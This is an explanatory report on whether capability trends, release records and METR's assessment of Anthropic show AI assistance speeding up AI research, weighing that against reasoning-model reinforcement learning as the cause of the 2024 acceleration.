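# Whether aggregate trends already show AI assistance speeding up AI progress

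## What is being measured, and what else could speed progress up

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Until recently, people did almost all of it. Now the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models at a given date) give a growing share of the work to the models themselves, which write and fix code, launch experiments, filter training data and grade other models' answers. AI assistance means using AI systems to do or speed up AI R&D.

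*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), an account of a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports that researchers at frontier companies often work with new models before the public can. One machine-learning researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Another participant was using internal tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone. But the report also cites a study in which AI tools slowed some software developers down, and participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off.

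The question matters because each generation of AI models might speed up work on the next. The computer scientist I. J. Good described an extreme version of this in 1964 and called it an "intelligence explosion". Anecdotes about single tasks cannot show whether anything like this has begun, because a task that goes ten times faster may be a small part of a long job. The broader test is whether overall progress has sped up and, if so, whether AI assistance is the reason.

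### From AI assistance to capability

AI assistance acts directly on research labour, the useful work that a lab's researchers get done. The labour uplift is the factor by which AI assistance multiplies that work. At an uplift of 2, each researcher does two days' work in one.

Labour alone does not improve a model, because researchers need compute (computation and the chips that supply it) to test their ideas. Research compute is the computation a lab uses for experiments, as opposed to final training runs and serving customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that labour and research compute limit each other, because ideas have to be tested and compute is useful only when there are worthwhile experiments to run.

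Together the two produce gains in algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute (the computation that goes into training one model) a lab needs to reach a fixed level of capability. Better methods and better data both improve it. Training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency gives effective compute. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, gives a simple example. If a later model uses twice the compute, and its algorithms need only half as much compute for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Capability rises with effective compute, so a lab can build a better model by using more chips or by finding better methods, and nobody can tell from the model's test scores alone which it did.

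A large gain in research labour can produce a much smaller gain in capability. Suppose that coding takes one day of a researcher's five-day week and an AI system reduces that time to zero. The other four days' work, such as choosing hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting results, takes as long as before. A week's work now takes four days, so the labour uplift is 5/4, or 1.25. Research compute has not grown, so the extra ideas must be tested on the same chips. In a simple model that gives labour and research compute equal weight, algorithmic efficiency then improves √1.25, or about 1.12, times as fast. If efficiency supplies half the growth of effective compute, and training compute, which coding tools don't affect, supplies the other half, then effective compute grows about 6% faster.

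A 6% speed-up would be nearly impossible to see. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, the best scores on its main capability index have recently risen by 14 points a year. The speed-up would add less than one point over a year, while the margin of error on a single leading model's score is about three points either way. The 1.25 is more of a lower bound than a forecast, since researchers whose coding takes no time will probably run experiments they would once have skipped. Even so, the example shows why flat trends are weak evidence that AI assistance is doing little.

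Cotra (2026) of METR, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the same chain in reverse, starting from a doubling in the growth of effective compute while training compute stays on its old path. Algorithmic efficiency would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (If chips and methods each contributed one doubling a year, methods would have to contribute three to raise the total from two to four.) Allowing for doubt about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Because labour is only one of two inputs to efficiency, the labour uplift must be roughly the square of that, or 4 to 9. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so holding the faster pace for several months requires a larger uplift, and Cotra's very uncertain guess is that about 10 is now needed. On this arithmetic, a claim that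 AI has doubled the pace of progress implies a drastic change in how much each researcher gets done.

### Four kinds of indicator

Researchers have looked for the effect at several stages between AI assistance and more capable models. Capability scores measure the last stage. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's estimate of a model's general ability, based on its results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps an internal version, the AECI, which also covers models it has not released. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. Scores like these could show whether overall progress has sped up, but not why, because they combine the effects of every cause.

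Release dates are easier to collect. If AI assistance shortens the work of building a model, companies might release new ones more often. But companies also choose when to release a model and how large an improvement deserves a new name, and those choices can change for commercial reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for a related problem: more frequent releases can by themselves make a capability trend look faster.

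Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are meant to separate the contribution of better methods and data from that of training compute. A speed-up in algorithmic efficiency would therefore be stronger evidence that AI is speeding up progress than a speed-up in capability scores. But the estimates are unreliable, because companies often keep their training compute secret and benchmarks go out of date within a few years. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of a tenfold improvement a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50 times. With a range that wide, the pace could change considerably without being detected.

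Output per researcher is the indicator AI assistance affects most directly, so it should move earliest and furthest, but it is also the least direct measure of capability. Anthropic has reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day into its shared codebase as they did in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of the job, as Kwa (2026) notes, so this does not mean they did eight times as much research. Kwa, a METR researcher, still infers a labour uplift above 2 from coding agents alone, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modelling.

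### Acceleration and one-off jumps

Acceleration is a lasting rise in the rate of progress, while a one-off jump is a sudden gain after which the old rate resumes. The two can look alike for months, and a trend line fitted across a jump is steeper than the rate before or after it.

The record from 2024 shows both a jump and an acceleration. In June, the best ECI score was 130, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On 12 September, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which learn through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful answers) to work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored almost 137. The best score had risen more in twelve weeks than non-reasoning models typically gained in a year, which Epoch AI puts at 6 points. If it had then gone back to rising 6 points a year, September 2024 would have been only a jump. It has instead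 risen 14 points a year since, which is an acceleration, whatever the cause.

Recent months are harder to judge. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had built by April 2026, scored well above the company's earlier trend. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd lists some ordinary explanations: one data point should barely move a trend, Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have just caught up, and the company may have increased training compute by an unusual amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessors, which hints at a model about five times larger. A jump of that size brings future progress forward, and a lab cannot repeat it every year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's work at Anthropic, accepts that public models alone could show a one-time jump at Mythos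 and an otherwise unchanged rate, but argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

Any claim of acceleration also needs a baseline. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. METR's findings about Anthropic concern a further change around October 2025. "Progress has doubled" could refer to the 2024 or the 2025 change, and evidence about what caused one does not show what caused the other.

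### What else was growing

Training compute, research compute, investment and the number of researchers all grew alongside AI assistance, and new training methods arrived. An input that grows at a constant rate can explain why progress continues, but an input can explain acceleration only if it started growing faster or its effect became stronger.

Training compute is the easiest of these to check, at least for someone with access to a company's records, which outsiders lack. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's team, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data, was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up there. Scale can also inflate measures of efficiency. Some methods give larger savings in larger training runs, so a lab that only scales up such a method will seem to have become better at research.

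Research compute is harder to treat as a separate cause, because AI assistance may be part of the reason it grows. Tadepalli argues that when each researcher can write experiments several times faster, the lab has a strong incentive to buy enough chips to run them all. The tools and the extra chips then speed up progress together, and the share credited to AI depends on the formula used to divide it between them.

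Money and headcount affect progress through the other inputs. Investment pays for chips, salaries and data. According to Epoch AI's essay on efficiency, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data-related costs, including the practice environments that reinforcement learning needs. Cotra writes that before AI contributed much, research labour grew at a roughly fixed exponential rate through hiring. Together with growing compute, this offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and kept progress on its earlier trend. Ordinary hiring is therefore part of the baseline, and only an unusual burst of it would count as a cause of acceleration.

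New training methods are the most serious alternative to AI assistance as an explanation for the 2024 change. According to Epoch AI, in the months around the first reasoning models, companies relied more on reinforcement learning and used more compute to run models, and the models began writing out long chains of reasoning before they answered. The term "reasoning models" covers all of these changes, and the available data cannot show which mattered most.

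### The record from 2023 to 2026

- **14 March 2023.** OpenAI released GPT-4, which scores 126 on the ECI. No model beat it by more than a point until April 2024.
- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models.
- **2025.** Coding agents spread through the labs. In a coding agent, a model reads a body of code, edits it, runs it and repairs the errors with limited supervision. Toner and colleagues quote Anthropic's account of its own staff using one, Claude Code, to find their way around unfamiliar code and to trace faults during security incidents. In November OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR (2025) had evaluated beforehand.
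- **By April 2026.** Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Fable 5 followed on 9 June, with an ECI score of 162.
- **By 30 September 2026.** OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were available, and Google was giving selected users its Gemini 4 Argon. In Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the benchmarking firm scored Argon level with GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's last model of comparable size, from seven months earlier, on an index of its own. Argon became available to everyone on 13 October, as Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, announced.

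Coding agents came into heavy use after the ECI steepened in 2024, so AI assistance is unlikely to have caused that change. From late 2025 onwards, AI assistance, research compute and new methods were all advancing together, so timing alone is not enough to separate their effects.

Three organizations interpret this record differently. Epoch AI dates the speed-up to 2024 and attributes it to reasoning models and the changes in training that came with them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the recent pace at Anthropic is about twice the earlier one and credits most of the gain to AI assistance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI systems are automating some of the work with people still involved.

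## The view that reasoning models explain the speed-up since 2024

On this view, AI progress sped up in 2024 because of a new training method, the reinforcement learning that produced the first reasoning models. foxphilip writes in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 may have shortened the doubling time of METR's time horizons from around seven months to around 3.5.

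Most of the statistics supporting this view come from Epoch AI and METR. Their trend studies measure how fast models improved, but not how much AI assistance the companies used. The case against AI assistance as the cause therefore also depends on arguments that reinforcement learning could have produced the speed-up by itself and that AI tools were too weak in 2024 to have produced it.

### A bend in the capability index

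Epoch AI's first study of the question covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. Epoch AI fitted two trends to the 17 models that set a new record on the ECI. One was a single straight line, which assumes a constant rate of progress. The other was two line segments that join at some date and can have different slopes. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates and kept the one whose segments passed closest to the points.

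The best date for the start of the speed-up was 8 April 2024. The top score rose 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast.

Two segments always fit at least as well as one line, because they can bend. Epoch AI therefore compared the fits on the Akaike and Bayesian information criteria, two standard scores that penalise extra parameters. Lower is better, and the two segments scored 43.6 against 48.8 on the first and 47.0 against 50.4 on the second. Epoch AI then randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and the two segments scored better about 90% of the time on the first criterion and 80% on the second. A change of pace is therefore likely, but not certain with only 17 data points. Its size is less clear, with a 90% interval for the new rate of 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

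The timing is a problem for this view, because the 90% interval for the date of the bend runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, and the first reasoning models came out in September 2024.

Part of the mismatch probably comes from the method. Because the segments have to join, the fit can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September 2024 and then climbed faster, joined segments could follow them only by turning upwards some months too early. But part of the mismatch is real. After barely moving for a year, the record rose at least three points between February and June 2024, before any reasoning model was on the market. This is consistent with Epoch AI's statement that the acceleration "roughly coincides" with the rise of reasoning models and with a growing focus on reinforcement learning.

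### Shorter doubling times for time horizons

METR's time horizons come from a different set of tests, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. Time horizons grow exponentially, so METR reports progress as a doubling time, which is shorter when progress is faster.

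Kwa and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up in 2024. METR's accompanying post, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gives a shorter doubling time for 2024 and 2025 alone. It also reports a doubling time of under three months on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of real programming tasks.

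METR (2026) repeated the exercise in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling times, in days, were as follows.

| Models included | Old tasks (170) | New tasks (228) |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| From 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| From 2024 | 109 | 89 |

On both sets of tasks, the doubling time gets shorter as the starting date moves later. (The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.) But changing the tasks also cut the doubling time since 2023 by a fifth, for mostly the same models. Under the new tasks, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the later GPT-5 rose by 55%, which makes the trend line steeper.

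Outside analysts have checked other parts of the method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The horizons changed considerably, but the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. One possible bias remains untested. If more skilled people took the harder tasks, the doubling time could change. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that it is much easier for a model's horizon to grow from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models' horizons grew through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so the scale may account for some of the apparent speed-up.

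Estimates of the speed-up therefore vary widely. A fall in the doubling time from 196 days to 89 suggests that progress became more than twice as fast. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 in 2024 and 210 historically, and called this perhaps 50% faster than the old pace. Epoch AI's estimate is lower still, at 40%, and dates the start of the speed-up to October 2024. That date fits the reasoning-model explanation better than April does, because it is a month after the first reasoning models appeared.

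### Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models

Epoch AI's first study compared only a straight line with a bent one. A bent line would also fit a smoothly steepening trend better than a straight line would. Whether the trend bends or curves smoothly matters because a new training method should change it around the time companies adopt the method, while AI assistance that grows with each generation of models should make it keep steepening.

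In April 2026 Epoch AI tested a wider choice of shapes on four measures of capability. Two were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon doubles at a steady rate. The third was an index of mathematical ability that Epoch AI built from several tests. The fourth used results from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unfamiliar data.

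In the mathematics index, for example, models take different tests, so their raw percentages are not comparable. Epoch AI assumed that model *i* answers question *j* correctly with probability σ(aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)), where θᵢ is the model's ability, bⱼ is the question's difficulty, and aⱼ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half. Epoch AI fitted all the values together to put every model on one scale, then rescaled it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

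Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the score and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Assumption about the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Each kind of model has its own level and its own rate |
| Piecewise linear | A straight line with at most one bend | Changes once, or never |
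| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + b·eᶜᵗ | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Rises without limit as the date t₀ approaches |

A flexible curve can fit past data closely and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI tested each curve on data not used to fit it. It fitted the curve to results up to a cutoff date, predicted later results and measured the error. Then it added one more observation and repeated the process, a method called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024.

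Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index combined, fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump, and their scores then rose roughly two to three times as fast as those of non-reasoning models. The main conclusions held under four ways of preparing the data, including one that corrects for more frequent releases.

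The ranking of the curves was close, however, and Epoch AI checked whether removing single observations or short stretches of data would change which one fit best. On each individual measure, several upward-curving shapes also fit well, and Epoch AI concludes that it cannot determine a precise growth rate. The study is therefore good evidence against a constant rate since 2023, but weaker evidence that progress changed pace once and then held steady.

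The winning curve also benefited from hindsight. Epoch AI chose the candidate curves in 2026, when people already knew that reasoning models had been a turning point, and cross-validation cannot correct for that. A forecaster in early 2024 would have had no reason to fit two lines.

### The benchmark that did not speed up

WeirdML gave a different result. A single straight line predicted its scores best, with no jump and no change of slope.

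Epoch AI's suggested explanation is that WeirdML tests models under unusually tight conditions, with five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies have not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at this kind of work, so it may have done little to improve models' WeirdML results. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, which companies have deliberately tried to improve.

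If AI assistance had made companies better at every part of building models, it should have raised scores on WeirdML along with those on other benchmarks. Epoch AI instead found that some benchmarks lagged, as would be expected if the speed-up came from a training method that improves the skills it exercises.

The evidence is limited, though. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too few to detect a modest change. AI assistance could also produce an uneven pattern if companies used it mainly to build practice tasks in programming and mathematics.

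More recent tests also show uneven progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's updated measurements, which include longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models are still improving exponentially on some kinds of work but are weaker on tasks that call for judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

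### How reinforcement learning could raise the slope

In the first stage, pre-training, a language model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out its reasoning, and a program checks each attempt, for example by running the code or comparing the answer with the known one. Training then adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. The cycle repeats on new and harder problems.

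Because a program grades a reasoning model's attempts at practice problems, a company can speed up training by adding chips and problems. The method is powerful where a computer can check the result, but much harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A program also scores METR's time-horizon tasks, so they should show the full gains.

Two OpenAI models released a month apart show how large the effect of reasoning can be. On METR's original tasks, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, had a time horizon of about 9 minutes. The reasoning model o1, released in December, reached about 39 minutes. That is a little over two doublings, or more than a year of progress at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

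The Chinese company DeepSeek provides a cleaner comparison, because it built its reasoning model, R1, on top of its earlier model V3. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the extra training used about 18% as much compute as V3 had taken. METR's measured time horizon rose from 18 minutes for V3 to 27 for R1, a gain that would have taken almost four months at the old pace, but the two models were released 25 days apart. METR's error margins on the two models overlap heavily, so this pair alone is weak evidence, but it fits the pattern.

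Researchers could have achieved the same gains in both comparisons without AI assistance, by devising the method and writing the code themselves.

Non-reasoning models also improved quickly on METR's tasks in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, had a time horizon of 19 minutes in June, and an updated version reached 30 minutes in October. Between those releases, OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first two reasoning models, reached 22 minutes. The claim that reasoning models caused the whole speed-up does not account for Claude's improvement, though the broader claim that companies were using more reinforcement learning may.

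### Why the gain may fade

Companies could scale up reinforcement learning quickly because they had been using so little compute for it. Suppose that pre-training a model takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning at first adds 0.1. Increasing reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to 100 units, only doubles the total, from about 100 units to 200. Another tenfold increase raises the total to 1,100. From then on, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

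Companies seem to have moved a long way along this path by mid-2025. In notes to its data, Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute as pre-training. For xAI's Grok 4, released that July, it assumes between 10% and 100%, and a slide from the launch implied the higher end.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 update, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with roughly threefold before 2024. Its best guess is that growth would slow during 2026 and return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending. Two years at the faster pace would still leave models with time horizons about ten times longer than the old trend implied, a lead of about two years. On this forecast, the faster growth that began in 2024 would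 last only a few years.

A commenter on the post thought the slowdown had already begun. The 80% time horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, looked nearly flat after GPT-4, climbed quickly, and then returned to its earlier slope after o3. The post's author found this interesting but wanted more data, since the 50% horizon showed no clear slowdown. METR describes the long-run trends at 50% and 80% as very similar.

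By November 2026, measurements of public models showed no clear sign that the speed-up was fading. METR's updated plot still shows exponential growth on some tasks, and the best ECI score has risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. The forecast put a full return to the old pace as late as 2027, so it could still come true. But a slowdown should have begun by now, and something has kept progress going, which could be larger pre-training runs, further room to scale reinforcement learning, or AI assistance.

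### The timing argument

The best evidence against AI assistance as the cause of the 2024 change is that the tools available at the time had limited abilities. On METR's original tasks, GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 5 minutes when OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the best model before April 2024 reached about 9 minutes. Companies built the mid-2024 models over the preceding months with tools of roughly that ability, which could suggest a function or find a simple bug but could not carry out an experiment that takes a researcher a day.

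A randomized trial supports this. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the trial found that AI models from early 2025, almost a year after the bend in the ECI, slowed down experienced open-source developers. METR's newer data suggests that later models speed developers up considerably. METR no longer trusts its estimate of the size of the speed-up, partly because some developers refused to join the trial, or held back tasks, when they expected AI to help a lot. The true speed-up is therefore probably larger than the data shows. The tools thus seem to have become useful for this kind of work sometime after early 2025.

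The trial involved volunteers working on open-source software, and staff at an AI company might have had better tools and known better how to use them. AI can also help with tasks that don't need a long time horizon. A model that can't write a large program can still grade answers or filter training text, and companies could have used models this way in 2024. These contributions might have helped with the new training methods, but there is no sign in the trend data that they sped up abruptly that spring or autumn. Given the timing argument, AI assistance is very unlikely to have caused most of the 2024 speed-up.

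### A second change in late 2025

The timing argument does not apply to the further change that METR finds at Anthropic from around October 2025. Coding agents had spread through the labs by then, so AI assistance could have sped up progress again after reinforcement learning had already done so.

Neither Epoch AI study could have ruled out a second change. The first study's data end in December 2025, and Epoch AI published the second in April 2026, so each had at most a few months of data from after October 2025. Both also rely on public models, while METR's team examined Anthropic's internal records.

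METR's time horizons were little help during those months either. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Taken at face value, that is a doubling every two months. But METR's tasks were nearly too easy by then, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with anything from hardly any progress to a very large jump.

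The two readings also differ on how capable AI tools must be before they greatly speed up a lab's work. *METR Time Horizons* guesses that AI would make companies' internal research about twice as fast once models had time horizons of around six months, or roughly 1,000 working hours, which might happen in early 2028. Cotra expected horizons of over 100 hours on similar software tasks by the end of 2026. If METR is right about Anthropic, progress there had already doubled in pace by October 2026, mostly because of AI assistance. That would be more than a year before the post's estimated date for six-month horizons.

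## The view that AI assistance has doubled the pace at a leading lab

The claim of a second speed-up rests on METR's assessment of one company, Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI assistance was probably the main reason. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and records of how Anthropic trained them, but Anthropic has kept most of that material secret. Outsiders can examine a trend in benchmark scores, but they have to trust METR on much of the rest.

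### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the assessment, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and staff use of AI. Mowshowitz quotes METR's own list, which also includes measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

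METR's access was limited. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither sought nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic therefore measured those models' scores itself, and METR analysed the scores but did not reproduce them.

METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. During this period, one member of the team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR also acknowledged, as Bot Mutiny notes, that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

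These are reasons for some caution about METR's independence, but they don't suggest that its staff hoped to find acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that they had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The result is a little more credible because it surprised people who follow the question closely.

### A baseline that starts in March 2024

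METR compared the pace of progress since October 2025 with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Some accounts were less precise about this baseline. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as working around twice as quickly as a year ago.

The choice of baseline matters because progress sped up in 2024. Epoch AI dates the change to April, and almost all of METR's baseline falls after it. About thirteen of the baseline's nineteen months also fall after the first reasoning models. If METR had compared 2026 with 2022 and 2023, reasoning models could have produced a doubling without AI assistance. But the baseline already includes the industry's faster pace, so a further doubling would bring progress to nearly four times its speed before 2024.

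That reasoning assumes that Anthropic sped up when the industry did. nostalgebraist (2024) disputes this in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that now includes a reply to METR. Splitting the ECI record by company, nostalgebraist finds that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, whose scores began rising about twice as fast that year. OpenAI led the field for long enough that its trend and the industry's were nearly the same. Anthropic's scores did not speed up in 2024 but did in late 2025, also by about two times, and the change is visible in the public ECI without any internal models. Each lab therefore sped up once, at different times, and the best score in the industry has not sped up twice. On this reading, Anthropic's late-2025 change could be the gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year after OpenAI's.

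This objection is serious because, if it is right, METR's baseline for Anthropic comes from before the reasoning-model speed-up. It also fits one of METR's own reasons for thinking the true acceleration might be smaller, which is that Anthropic's earlier rate may have been unusually slow. However, Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, about eight months before the change, so a late speed-up would have to mean that the company was slow to scale up a method it already had. Data on how much compute Anthropic put into each kind of training could test this. METR has seen those data, but the public has not.

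### The rise in Anthropic's capability index

METR's main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's in-house capability index. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day most Anthropic employees got access in place of a launch date. The table gives METR's estimates of how fast progress has been since October 2025, as a multiple of the baseline rate.

| Analysis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
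|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using unpublished evidence as well | About 2 (1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising) |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as about 29 AECI points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15.

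The 95% interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa says it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. The index also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic has barely sped up, to 2.9, nearly triple its earlier pace. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. All the estimates are above 1, so it is much more certain that Anthropic has sped up than by how much.

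METR gives two possible explanations for why the estimate drops to 1.4 when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case other companies' scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's real pace, and the estimate from its own models would be the better one. It is unclear from the published data which explanation is right.

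Two more limits apply to every row of the table. The estimates concern well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result, and METR considers the link to broader ability in real work uncertain. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated. Its best models get most of the questions right, so further gains are hard to see. The difficulty is general. Two weeks later, Kinniment and colleagues said in the title of their work on public models that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are "getting harder to measure".

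### A jump, a steeper slope, or both

Claude Mythos Preview looked like a one-off jump, which would steepen a fitted trend line even if the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz argues that the pace also changed, based on models that Anthropic never released. An earlier estimate, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, put the acceleration at about 1.7 times, and adding more recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Brinsa also reports that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

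This rules out a jump with no change of pace afterwards, but not a jump with a smaller change of pace, which dprkay tested by redrawing METR's chart. The redrawn chart used only the largest type of Claude model at each date and allowed for a jump at Mythos. The slope after the jump was 1.63 times the slope before. A new model should take some time to affect the work on its successors, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, which raised the ratio to 1.69. Both lines matched the data well.

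If dprkay is right, the lasting part of the speed-up is closer to 1.6 or 1.7 than to 1.9, and the rest is a one-off gain. These estimates are one commenter's fits to a few points with large error bars, and dprkay acknowledges that the whole pattern may be noise. Still, a reader can accept METR's data and main conclusion and arrive at a noticeably lower figure for acceleration in the strict sense.

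The redrawn chart also raises a question about compute. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Yet Mythos Preview was so much better than Claude Opus 4.7, an ordinary model from about the same period, that dprkay finds it hard not to assume a jump, and a larger training run is the obvious way to get one. Perhaps Mythos was on Anthropic's usual compute trend and Opus 4.7 was well below it. Or METR may have meant only that compute did not start doubling faster, which would leave room for one unusually large run. Anthropic's compute record would answer the question, but it is not public.

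dprkay's own conclusion is that METR is right about the present pace but that it is recent, and that for much of 2026 the figure was closer to 1.5.

### Why METR credits most of the speed-up to AI

METR estimates that AI causes a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, and describes this as a subjective judgement with substantial uncertainty. It thinks that other factors probably played a large part when the pace picked up in late 2025, and that AI assistance had become the main factor by October 2026.

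Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the speedup, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. This is consistent with a calculation in which causes multiply, with AI contributing a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74, and everything else contributing about 1.15. Applying the same calculation to METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 gives a factor of 1.2 to 2.4 for AI, without accounting for uncertainty in the 80%.

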